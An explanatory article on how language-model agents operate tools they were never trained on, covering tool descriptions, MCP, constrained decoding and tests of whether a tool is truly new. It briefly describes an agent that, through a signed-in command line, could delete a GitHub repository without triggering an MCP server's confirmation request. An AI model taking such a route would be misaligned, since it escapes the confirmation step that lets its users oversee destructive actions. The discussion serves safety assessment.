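# How language-model agents use tools they were never trained on

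## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a program or device, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers rarely train an agent on every program it will use. Instead, they or their customers give it written descriptions of the unfamiliar programs, and the agent can often use the programs from those descriptions. Some arguments about AI safety rely on this ability, because it would let a model act through channels that nobody had in mind during its training.

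A modest example of the ability comes from *tok* (Deja, October 2026). The paper introduced a plain-text notation, also called tok, for business processes, such as the steps a library follows to borrow a book from another library. The established notation, BPMN, stores the same content in a bulky XML format. Deja gave a one-page reference and 87 written process descriptions to four language models that were new to tok. The models wrote valid tok for 85.7% to 100% of the descriptions. When Deja ran them as agents, with a short instruction document and a callable checker that reported each fault and its line, they wrote valid tok for 97.6% to 100%.

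The result needs qualifying, because the same models wrote valid BPMN XML for every description and so did worse in the unfamiliar notation. "Valid" means that a document passes the BPMN schema and a set of correctness rules, though it can still get the process wrong. Also, tok takes its process elements one for one from BPMN, and anyone who knows BPMN will recognise keywords such as "pool", "lane" and "xor". The models therefore had to learn a new grammar for ideas they probably already knew.

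### Terms

A tool is a function, program, service or device that an agent can call and whose result it can read. Examples include Deja's checker, a calculator, a search engine, and a robot controlled through a program that accepts commands. An actuator is any means by which a system's output changes the world. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) separates tools that perceive (fetching the time), compute (a calculator) and act (posting to a website). Only the tools that act are actuators. In practice, this distinction applies more to calls than to tools. A database, one of the paper's examples, can return a record in response to one command and insert one in response to the next. Whether a tool is an actuator therefore depends on everything it permits, not just on its main use.

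In current usage, any language model that calls tools in a loop counts as an "agent". The textbook definition is stricter. Wang and colleagues quote Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and they conclude that a model with only a calculator arguably does not qualify.

An agent learns about a new tool mainly from the tool description, a text that gives the tool's name, purpose, inputs and sometimes its outputs and limits. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that other software executes.

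Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large and varied body of text, including a lot of code and software documentation. Post-training is everything that comes later, chiefly supervised fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from rewards. Post-training now usually includes practice at calling tools, so when a model can use a tool it was never trained on, it is hard to tell which stage produced the ability.

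An unfamiliar tool is one that is absent from the model's training data or has been changed so that remembered usage no longer works. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that a model using such a tool has to understand documentation and cannot rely on memorised patterns of calls. Zero-shot use means using a tool from its description alone, with no demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt) and no further training on that tool.

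A model can use a specialised tool without the use being zero-shot. In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres, and two days later 246 metres, along routes on Mars that Anthropic's model Claude had planned, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a specialised language that dates from an earlier rover mission. But Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Neither account establishes that the language was new to the model.

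Perseverance's AutoNav software is also close to a narrow system, which is an AI system trained for one kind of task, whose knowledge and outputs are limited to that task. AutoNav steers the rover around obstacles between the waypoints of a route. It has data on the terrain only from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead, whereas Claude worked from images taken in orbit. Chess engines and classifiers that detect tumours in scans fit the definition more closely.

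### The claim in three parts

The claim about safety runs roughly as follows. Broad knowledge from pretraining lets one model exploit means of action that its developers never prepared it for, while a narrow system could not. That sentence contains three separate claims:

1. Language models can operate unfamiliar tools from their descriptions.
2. Broad pretraining is what makes this possible.
3. A narrow system given the same tool could not do it.

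Each of them could be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

The claim that models can operate unfamiliar tools is the easiest to test. A researcher needs a tool that is certainly new to the model, a description of it, and a way to score the outcome. Deja's study provides this kind of evidence. The choice of score matters a good deal, since a model may write calls that the tool accepts but that do nothing useful. The claim is only about whether a model can use a tool, not whether it would use one in ways its operators did not intend.

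The role of pretraining is harder to determine. A model that practised on thousands of other tools during post-training may have learned a general routine of reading a description and filling in the inputs, and that routine might explain most of its success with a new tool. Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training requires comparing models that differ in only one of the two stages. Deja tested finished models without this comparison, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

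The experiment has to include a narrow system, and the experimenters have to decide what "given the same tool" means for it. An engineer can often write software that connects a narrow system's outputs to a new tool, but then the engineer deserves part of the credit.

### Why it matters for safety

If the whole claim holds, a model's training tasks do not show what it could do with tools added later. They would be a much better guide to the limits of a narrow system. Safety testers examine a model with the tools they thought to include, but after release a customer may connect it to others, such as a payment service or a laboratory instrument. This changes what the model can do without changing the model, and the customer may have no safety training and no contact with the developer.

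Anthropic's experiments with an off-the-shelf robot dog illustrate the problem. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, working on its own, got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, connected to the dog's camera and laser sensor and wrote a working program to control it. The researcher present did little more than plug in a laptop, enter the first prompt and approve commands. The model still failed to fetch a beach ball, because it could not steer the ball back with any precision. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general scaling and say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. If so, a list of the skills Anthropic set out to teach would have been a poor guide to what Opus 4.7 could do with the dog. However, the dog was a commercial product that the model may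 well have read about, so it may not have been an unfamiliar tool in the strict sense.

The parts of the claim also matter separately, because they affect how developers and assessors could handle the risk. If the skill comes mostly from practice with tools in post-training, a developer could weaken it by leaving that practice out. If it comes from pretraining, the developer largely loses that option, because the same broad knowledge makes the model useful for everything else. If models do well only with tools that resemble ones they know, an assessor could partly judge the risk by checking for resemblance.

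### From trained-in tools to described tools

Developers trained the first tool-using language models on particular tools, so the claim would have made little sense for them. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that learned to search the web and quote pages through a text-only browser, partly by imitating people who did the same. Google's LaMDA (2022), a conversational model, learned to use a calculator, a translator and a search system. Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, generated its own training data by inserting possible tool calls into text and keeping the ones that made the text easier to predict. Qi and colleagues class Toolformer's tool set as closed, meaning fixed and known at training time. Adding a tool to such a system required more training.

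In 2023, OpenAI began letting its models use tools that were described in the prompt instead of learned in training. With ChatGPT plugins, released in March, an outside company could publish a description of its service, and ChatGPT would read it during the conversation. Function calling, released in June, let any developer send descriptions of functions along with a request. The models still learned the general skill of calling tools in training. OpenAI had fine-tuned them to produce such calls, and *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) likewise treats function calling as a structured output of a post-trained model.

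Developers still had to build each connection by hand. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented a common standard to replace these custom connections. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server provides a list of tools with their descriptions. The software around the model requests this list and passes it to the model, so a model may first encounter a tool in the middle of a task. Anthropic transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

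Tool descriptions are also getting richer. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), a server can now supply "skills", which are written instructions, alongside its tools, though the feature is still in public beta. This complicates the idea of using a tool from its description alone, because a model given a manual faces an easier test than one given a single line. Success with a manual is little evidence that a model would succeed with a single line.

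### How many tools there are

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) give the fullest count of MCP tools in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected 368,754 server listings from 17 online marketplaces. After removing duplicates, they had 124,267 distinct servers with accessible source code. They extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the 110,482 servers written in the seven most common programming languages. The count excludes companies' private servers and includes unmaintained projects, so it measures what is publicly available rather than what agents use.

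About 85% of the tools that Tang and colleagues could classify serve fields other than software development, such as finance, media and healthcare. No developer could train a model on every tool, and tests of agents cover only a small fraction. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that gives agents tasks on real servers, covers 220 tools. Roughly a fifth of the extracted specifications had no readable description or did not state the tool's inputs, although the automatic extraction may have caused some of these gaps.

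Most of the million-odd tools are probably not very strange to a current model. Tang and colleagues grouped them by function and found that 98.5% had at least one counterpart that performs the same operation. For example, eighteen different tools send an email through Gmail. A model that has never seen one of these has very likely seen something like it, so success with it would be weak evidence for the claim. The grouping is approximate. In a check on a sample of 200 tools, 85% of the pairs that shared a group were comparable, but the pattern is strong enough to hold despite these errors. Nearly a quarter of the distinct capabilities, such as managing pronunciation dictionaries, had only one tool, and these tools are better places to look for real novelty.

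Use has grown quickly too. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who maintain the standard, counted more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025 (*Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). An unknown share of these downloads comes from automated systems, so the number of users cannot be inferred from them. Tool calls are a more direct measure of use. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

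### Questions for an assessor

Somebody who has to judge the claim for a particular model and a particular tool needs answers to the following, roughly in this order:

- How does the description reach the model, and what turns the model's text into an action?
- Was the tool new to the model, or had the model seen it, or a near copy, in training?
- Did the model work from documentation alone, or did it also have demonstrations?
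- What happens when the description is poor, wrong or missing?
- How often does the agent finish real tasks with real tools, and does it succeed every time or only on some attempts?
- How much of the skill comes from pretraining, and how much from post-training on other tools?
- Does the skill extend to laboratory equipment and robots, where mistakes are physical?
- What could a specialised system do with the same tool?
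- What should an operator check before giving the tool to a model already in use?

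## How a written description becomes an action

A language model produces only text, so other software has to open the valve, send the email or drive the robot. For example, suppose a grower wants an agent to operate `set_vent`, a program that moves the roof vents of a greenhouse.

### One tool from start to finish

The grower begins by describing the program. Anthropic's *Define tools* asks for a name, a plain-text description and an input schema, which lists the inputs and their types. OpenAI's format is much the same. In JSON, a common notation for structured data, the description could look like this:

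```json
{
  "name": "set_vent",
  "description": "Opens or closes the roof vents in one zone. 0 degrees is closed, 60 is fully open. The vents close again when the duration ends. Does not report the temperature.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "zone": {"type": "string", "enum": ["seedlings", "tomatoes", "orchids"]},
      "angle": {"type": "integer", "description": "Opening in degrees"},
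      "duration": {"type": "integer", "description": "Minutes until closing"}
    },
    "required": ["zone", "angle", "duration"]
  }
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a closed list of permitted values.

The grower's application sends this description with each request. Anthropic's software adds it to the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. That prompt opens with a sentence telling the model it has tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool descriptions and any instructions the grower has added. The program stays on the grower's computer. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives the schema and later the results, but never the code.

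Now the grower types that the seedlings are too hot and need plenty of air for half an hour. The model responds with a call:

```json
{"name": "set_vent",
 "input": {"zone": "seedlings", "angle": 60, "duration": 30}}
```

Nothing has moved yet. The application reads the name and the inputs, checks them against the schema and passes them to the program. But it is a windy day, and the vent controller has a safety limit that the grower forgot to describe. The application therefore returns an error:

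```json
{"is_error": true,
 "content": "Wind 48 km/h. Maximum angle is 20. Vents not moved."}
```

The application adds the call and the error to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model, which tries again:

```json
{"name": "set_vent",
 "input": {"zone": "seedlings", "angle": 20, "duration": 30}}
```

This time the motor turns, and the program returns a confirmation. The model writes the grower an ordinary reply, which ought to mention the wind. The loop ends because the reply contains no call. Anthropic says in *Handle tool calls* that Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user, though the wording of the error can affect how well the retries work.

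For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers. A single request may then trigger several searches before the customer's application receives anything, so the application cannot check each call.

### The formula

At every step the model samples an action *a* from a probability distribution:

*a* ~ π(*a* | *q*, *D*, *h*)

Here *q* is the request, *D* is the set of tool descriptions, *h* is the history of calls, results and errors so far, and π is the model with its weights fixed. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) also describes tool calling as generating text from the query and the descriptions. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, include the history too.

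An action is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The model generates them one at a time, so the probability of a whole action is a product:

π(*a* | *q*, *D*, *h*) = ∏ *p*(*aᵢ* | *a*₁, …, *aᵢ*₋₁, *q*, *D*, *h*)

In the greenhouse example, *h* is empty at the first call. By the second call, it contains the failed call and the message about the wind, so an angle of 20 is far more likely. The request, the description and the weights have not changed. What the model has "learned" about wind is only in the history, so a new conversation starts without it.

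The formula also shows why a new tool needs no new model. The action is text, and the model writes `set_vent` and `"angle": 20` with the same tokens it uses for everything else. Adding the vent changes *D* and leaves the weights and the output vocabulary as they were. (A narrow system with a fixed output layer, such as one output per legal chess move, has no spare output for a vent.)

This shows only that the model can write the call. How likely it is to write the right one depends on π, and therefore on training. Anthropic publishes its own schemas for a handful of common tools, including a command line, a text editor and a browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use exactly those schemas. It says that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Anthropic gives no figures, but its statement implies that a description in the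 prompt does not fully replace practice.

### What the model has to know

A model needs several kinds of knowledge to turn the grower's request into a sensible tool call, and it can have some of them without the others.

Much of the task is understanding ordinary language. The model has to turn "plenty of air" into a large angle and "half an hour" into 30, since the schema specifies minutes. It also needs to know how such interfaces usually work. Every required field needs a value, an enum accepts only the values on its list, and an error that gives a maximum means a smaller number will probably work. The grower explained none of this. A model could have learned it from code and documentation in pretraining, or from practice with other tools in post-training.

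Predicting what the call will change is harder. The description leaves out that cold air can kill seedlings and that an open vent lets out moisture, because growers already know this. A model that has read about horticulture can supply these facts, but one that had learned only how to call tools could not. If broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar tools, it probably helps most with predicting a call's effects.

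The agent also has to know when to stop and when to ask before starting. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather without naming a place. Claude Opus, the larger model, will usually ask where, while Claude Sonnet may fill in New York and make the call. A wrong guess about the weather does little harm, but an agent that guesses the same way could open the wrong vent on a frosty night.

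Tests that count only well-formed calls mostly measure whether a model can follow interface conventions. A model can follow them perfectly and still be unable to predict how opening a vent will affect a seedling.

### Constrained output

Developers can prevent malformed calls almost entirely. The technique, constrained output, acts at the moment when the model selects its next token. As the tutorial *Tool calling & constrained decoding* explains, software keeps track of which tokens would still be legal under the schema and masks all the others. If *L* is the set of legal tokens, the new probability of a token *x* in *L* is

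*p′*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*y*), summing over all *y* in *L*

and every other token has probability zero. After `"zone":` the model can only go on to write one of the three zones.

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, turning on this feature guarantees that the tool's name will be one from the list and that the inputs will match the schema. For example, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers will always get `2` rather than `"two"`. OpenAI has offered a similar guarantee since 2024. Both guarantees require a schema that uses only the supported parts of the JSON Schema standard.

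None of this ensures that a call is correct. The mask permits both 20 degrees and 60, since both are whole numbers. It may also hide a mistake. If the grower asks for air in the cucumber house, which has no vents, an unconstrained model might write "cucumbers", and the application would reject the call. With the mask, if the model makes a call at all, it has to name a real zone, so the wrong vents open without any error.

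Schemas also leave out much of what a tool's user needs to know. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a support-ticket tool whose schema defines the due date as a string but doesn't specify the date format or how the escalation level relates to the priority. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%, so the missing conventions evidently matter.

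Sigdel and Baral separate three kinds of failure. A call can violate the schema, it can satisfy the schema but fail when the program runs, as the 60-degree call did in the wind, or it can run without error but be the wrong thing to do. They gave a model tools for diagnosing software faults, described either in prose or in a schema with identical content, and allowed it between 3 and 12 steps. Schemas reduced schema violations but not the number of calls that ran and were wrong. The distinction is more useful than the measurement, because the model did not complete a single task under any condition. This is not very surprising, since it was a version of Qwen2.5 with only half a billion parameters.

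### What happens inside the model

Researchers have recently begun to study tool selection by reading and altering a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce its next token.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied how a model decides whether to call a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers averaged the difference in activations at one layer across 300 such pairs to get a single vector. Adding this vector made the model start a tool call on every held-out "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" requests.

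The same vector, rescaled, had the same effect with tools for web search, databases and email, none of which appeared in the coding requests. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. There, adding the vector produced a call at 70% of the points where the model would have replied in text, and removing it prevented 37% of calls. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

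Gong and colleagues also found that the part of the prompt that specifies the tool-call format makes the model strongly inclined to call tools by default. Verbs such as "discuss" suppress this tendency, while verbs such as "write" have little effect on it.

So these models do not seem to learn separately for each tool when to call it. That would help explain why a new description is enough to prompt a call. But web search, databases and email are among the most familiar tools, and nobody has yet repeated the test with a tool that is certainly new to the model.

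Changing a model's activations can change which tool it calls, but not reliably. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two of these averages to the model's activations on a new request switched its call from one tool to the other in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on which of the eight models was tested. Without the change, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs. With real services from the ToolBench collection, the method usually produced a call in the right subject area, such as finance, but to the right tool only about a third of the time or less. It never switched a call between `send_email` and `send_message`.

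The activations could merely record what the request is about. Wu and colleagues note that a simple program that reads only the request can identify the needed tool about as well. But steering still worked in roughly half of the pairs when all the tools concerned airline bookings, which suggests that the activations record more than the topic. The method also gives a weak warning of mistakes, because wrong calls are more common when a request lies about equally close to two tools. The warning scored between 0.61 and 0.78 on four models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

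Both studies used open models far smaller than the leading ones, and Wu and colleagues leave open which stage of training builds the mechanism.

### Finding a tool among thousands

Anthropic reports that the most common failures in practice are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* says that Claude gets worse at choosing once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. Long lists also use a lot of tokens. The 58 tools on five ordinary MCP servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything.

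The usual remedy is to leave most descriptions out of the prompt and give the model a tool for finding them. Anthropic's version lets developers register up to 10,000 tools. The model writes a search, either as a text pattern or in plain words, and the software compares it with the names, descriptions and inputs of all the tools. By default, the software returns up to five matches and inserts their full descriptions into the conversation. The model then calls one as usual. The greenhouse agent might search for "vent" and receive `set_vent`, but if the grower had named the tool `actuator_3` and described it as "runs actuator", the search would return nothing.

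Developers have measured the effects on their own systems:

| Source | Test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large tool libraries, internal tests | About 85% fewer | Claude Opus 4: 49% to 74%; Opus 4.5: 79.5% to 88.1% |
| OpenAI | 250 MCP-Atlas tasks, 36 servers, GPT-5.4 | 47% fewer | Unchanged |

The OpenAI figures come from *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026). Tzolov (2025), in *Smart Tool Selection*, measured token savings of 34% to 64% with models from several companies. The saving in tokens is therefore well supported, although its size depends on how many tools a developer starts with. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because it was much smaller for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4, and OpenAI found none. Newer models may cope better with long lists, but the tests used different tasks, so their results can't confirm this.

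With tool search, *D* can also grow in the middle of a task. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that new descriptions go at the end of the model's context, which is all the text the model is working from. The developer's application may also supply tools that were not in the original request. OpenAI calls this an advanced use and tells developers to expose only definitions they trust. An assessor who reads the list of tools at the start of a task may therefore miss some that the agent has by the end.

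### General tools and unlisted actuators

Some agents find new programs without any tool descriptions. Suppose the grower gives the agent a command line, where it can run any program installed on the computer. The agent types `greenhouse --help` and gets a list of subcommands: `vent`, `irrigation`, `lamps`, `heating`. It types `greenhouse vent --help`, reads about zones and angles, and opens the vent. Haldar says in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* that agents are surprisingly good at exploring programs this way.

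In the formula, *D* contained only the command line throughout, and the documentation for the vent was added to *h* as the result of a call. The agent also learned about the irrigation, the lamps and the heating, which the grower may not have intended. Although the command line is its only listed tool, its actuators include everything that the computer's programs and passwords allow.

The "skills" mentioned earlier, which an agent loads when it needs them, work similarly. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, points out that a skill adds no tool description to the context and only teaches the agent to use its existing tools better. He argues that the reinforcement learning that made Claude good at calling tools carries over to programs it discovers through skills, because it still runs and combines commands in the same way. He offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible. It also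 makes it less clear what counts as a tool the model was never trained on, since the greenhouse program is new to the model but is operated through the command line, one of the tools the model has practised most.

Web services can be made available to agents in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP*, the internet company Cloudflare offers agents two tools, one to search its functions and one to execute them. The descriptions of the two tools take up roughly 1,000 tokens, and the tools cover about 2,500 functions.

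A model that operates a browser from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard, doesn't need a description of each site. OpenAI quotes a customer who tried GPT-5.4 on around 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on 95% at the first attempt and on all of them within three, compared with 73% to 79% for earlier models. This evidence is a customer's testimonial on a launch page, not a controlled test, and many of the sites must look alike. Even so, the model evidently managed without 30,000 separate tool descriptions, which would be impractical to write.

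A single call to a general tool can also carry out many actions. Anthropic lets Claude write a short program that calls other tools, and one program can make twenty or more calls. The model receives only the program's final output, not the intermediate results. This cut average token use by 37% on complex research tasks. But if the greenhouse agent wrote a program to open every vent in turn, it would learn about the wind only if the program included the error in its output.

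Safeguards attached to a particular tool may not cover these routes. AI in Testing Daily's *MCP Pauses, Router Prompt Leaks, and Dirty Workspace Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an MCP server can pause mid-call to ask the user for confirmation, for example before deleting a GitHub repository. But Haldar's agents run on a machine already signed in to GitHub's command-line program. An agent in that position could delete the repository from the command line without triggering the server's confirmation request.

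## Checking that the tool is new to the model

A model that sends an email through a Gmail tool may do so from memory, without using the tool's description. Nearly all the public MCP tools that Tang and colleagues counted have counterparts, so most tests with real tools have this problem to some degree.

Models can also call tools that nobody has described to them. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times although the prompt did not define it. The researchers then sampled the model's calls to reconstruct the tools it had learned in training. One of them was `open_file`, which takes a path and, optionally, a first and last line. If a tester had supplied a tool with that name and a full description, a correct call would not have shown that the model used the description.

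Asking a model which tools it knows is not a reliable check, because it can name tools that don't exist. In its text, gpt-oss mentioned more than 170 names from a single family of tools. Most appeared rarely, and the researchers concluded that these were invented. To find the real ones, they had to compare the model's statements with its actual calls.

### Ways to make a tool new

A tool can be new in its name, its inputs, its behaviour or the idea behind it. Deja's tok notation, for example, had a new grammar but familiar ideas. The table below shows six ways to make a tool new, with the greenhouse program `set_vent` as the tool. They run roughly from weakest to strongest, with stronger ones making it harder for a model to succeed from memory.

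| Method | Greenhouse example | What success rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `set_vent` becomes `adjust_roof_flap` | Recall of the exact name | The model may recognise the rest of the interface |
| Private interface | A program the grower wrote and never published | Recall of its documentation, if nothing leaked | It may closely resemble a public tool |
| Release after the training cutoff | A vent controller launched last month | Recall of this version | Earlier versions and previews may be similar |
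| Random identifiers | `set_vent` becomes `tool_7f3a` | Guessing from the name | The inputs and the operation may still be familiar |
| Synthetic application | An invented greenhouse with its own commands and records | Recall of the interface and its data | The designer probably followed common conventions |
| Familiar name, changed behaviour | `set_vent`, but 0 degrees is now fully open and 60 is closed | Success from memory, which would give the wrong angle | The model may still be unable to learn a wholly new idea |

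The order is a judgement, and a careful version of one method can be better than a careless version of the next. Testers can also combine methods. Hsieh and colleagues, whose experiment the next section describes, renamed the commands of a cloud-computing service. An invented application is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on similar invented applications, a practice that a later section covers.

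An outside tester usually has to take the owner's word that nothing about a private interface was published. Many private interfaces are also thin layers over public services. A release date is easier to check, but the tester has to compare it with each model's training cutoff.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, used release dates to find material new to the models. They collected 270 changes to widely used Python libraries from versions released after December 2023 and asked 11 models to write code that used them. Given only a short note about the change, the models used it at least partly in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of the resulting programs ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. Documentation helped a good deal even when the models could not have remembered the right answer, though about a third of the programs still failed.

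The study provides limited evidence about new tools. Only 97 of the 270 changes were additions, and the rest altered or removed functions that the models may have known well. One of the model families derives from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, so its training text may include some of the changes. All the models are also far weaker than current ones.

Only 16.4% of the programs that did not adopt a change fell back on the old function, while 42.1% left out the required function altogether.

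In an earlier experiment, described in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 alter the names, inputs and response formats of the tools in an existing benchmark. The prompt still described the old versions, so a model had to discover the changes from the server's responses. Performance fell sharply for a model that had learned only the old usage. The experiment tests whether a model can recover from a wrong description, but it can't show whether the model would have followed a correct one.

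### The no-description control

The basic control is to run the same tasks again without the tool's description. If the model does just as well, either the tool was not new to it or the task was easy to guess.

Deleting only the description text is rarely enough. The greenhouse model would still receive the names `set_vent`, `zone`, `angle` and `duration`, which reveal most of how to use the tool. A strict test also replaces these names with arbitrary labels and makes error messages uninformative, because "Maximum angle is 20" reveals what the number means. Instead of changing the error messages, the tester can score only the first call, which the model makes before receiving any errors.

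Let *A*₁ be the share of tasks the model completes with the description and *A*₀ the share it completes without it. The description's contribution is the difference *A*₁ − *A*₀. If the two runs use *n* independent tasks each, the standard error of that difference is

√[ (*A*₁(1 − *A*₁) + *A*₀(1 − *A*₀)) / *n* ]

If an agent scores 80% on 100 tasks with the tool's description and 60% on 100 tasks without it, the description adds 20 points, with a standard error of about 6. The true gain could plausibly be between 8 and 32 points. Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task usually narrows this range.

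*OpaqueToolsBench* includes a strict version of the control. It starts from tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of whether models call tools correctly. It deletes the documentation of every function and replaces the function's name with a different label in each task, so a model can't carry what it learned from one task to another. Easier versions restore either the descriptions or the names of the inputs. Each task offers only two to four functions, so a model that picked one at random would choose correctly about a third of the time. A tester has to subtract this chance rate before crediting the model with any skill.

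*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) applied a looser version to real work. Its agent, GradleFixer, repairs Android apps that fail to build. The researchers masked the names of its tools, the key words in their descriptions, or both:

| What the agent had | Repaired at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Full tool definitions | 74.0% |
| Names masked | 73.5% |
| Descriptions masked | 63.4% |
| Names and descriptions masked | 64.9% |
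| Only a command line | 54.3% |

Masking the names made almost no difference when the descriptions were intact. Masking the descriptions lowered the repair rate by about ten points, so the agent evidently used them. But with both masked, it repaired nearly 65% of the builds, more than it repaired from a command line. The researchers credit the structure of the tools, which limited the agent to a few reliable actions. The agent may also have worked out what some tools did by trying them. The headline score of 74% is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent understood the descriptions.

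### How benchmark tools compare with real ones

The error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but many BFCL tasks share a tool. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) measured this repetition and compared it with real tools.

The real tools came from a census of the official MCP registry, which listed 24,135 servers in August 2026. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, a public collection of software packages. Afsar tried to start each server once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange with Afsar's software, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages.

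The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. Afsar compared their names and descriptions with those in BFCL and in UltraTool, another benchmark:

| Collection | Tool records | Exact repeats | Near-duplicates among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real MCP tools | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| BFCL, version 4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| UltraTool, English | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% |

Here, a near-duplicate is a tool whose wording has a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to that of at least one other tool. Among the real tools, every near-duplicate came from the same server as its match, such as a project's `list_x` and `get_x`. In BFCL, almost all near-duplicates came from different tasks than their matches.

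The 8,726 BFCL records contain only 2,724 distinct tools, so a tester who treats each record as a new tool will greatly overestimate how many new tools a model has mastered. If a developer splits the records at random into training and test sets, the same tool can easily end up in both. Some of the exact repetition is harmless, since a benchmark can reasonably include several questions about one tool. The repetition rate also depends on which files are counted, and Afsar's count leaves out the tools for multi-turn tasks, which BFCL stores separately. Showing that a particular model trained on BFCL would take a separate check, such as the no-description control, because repetition alone doesn't show it.

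The low rates for real tools and Tang and colleagues' finding that nearly all of them have counterparts can both be right, because Afsar's method compares words and would count two email tools as different if their developers described them differently. A new MCP server usually offers familiar functions described in new words, so a model has to read the descriptions but seldom has to learn a new idea.

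Testers can accidentally choose tools that the model is more likely to know. When Afsar ran the same check on 24 servers hand-picked because they were popular or served as reference examples, 16 worked. Testers who want servers that start reliably will tend to choose ones like these, which are also the most likely to appear in training data.

The registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 in the 39 days before the August census, about 195 a day, so an assessor can find plenty of tools that are newer than a given model. But in Afsar's sample, 58.8% of the tools lacked the optional labels that show, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it. A model can't supply this missing information from memory for a new service, as it might for a well-known one.

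### Whether models read descriptions or lean on names

Replacing a tool's name while keeping its description shows how much a model depended on the name. The resulting loss in performance ranges from none to almost total, and seems to depend heavily on the type of interface.

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turns questions about 11 databases into tasks for tool-using agents, with three kinds of interface to the same data. SLOT has seven general tools, such as `filter_data` and `sort_data`, that an agent must combine. SEL splits these into many narrower tools, including a separate one for retrieving each column. REST has one tool for each question, so the agent only has to find it and fill in the inputs.

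They then replaced every function name with a numbered label such as `FUNC_12`, did the same to the input names, and left the descriptions in place.

| Interface | Tools available per question | Calls needed | Tasks completed with normal names | After renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7 | 2.7 on average | 6–15% | Nearly zero |
| SEL | 49 on average | 2.9 on average | 5–17% | Nearly zero |
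| REST | 125 on average | 1 | 32–50% | About 3% lower |

The REST result is good evidence that the agents could work from descriptions. The description of one of these tools, "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", is enough to identify it whatever its name. An agent that relied on names could not have picked it out from about 125 numbered tools.

The drop on SLOT and SEL is harder to interpret. Elder and colleagues attribute it to the generic descriptions of those tools, which were harder to understand. That may be part of the reason, but `sort_data` is plainly described as sorting data by a chosen key. The number of calls probably matters too, because when an agent needs three correct calls in a row, any added confusion can cause an error at each one. The agents were also failing most of these tasks before the renaming, so the fall to "nearly zero" is at most 17 points.

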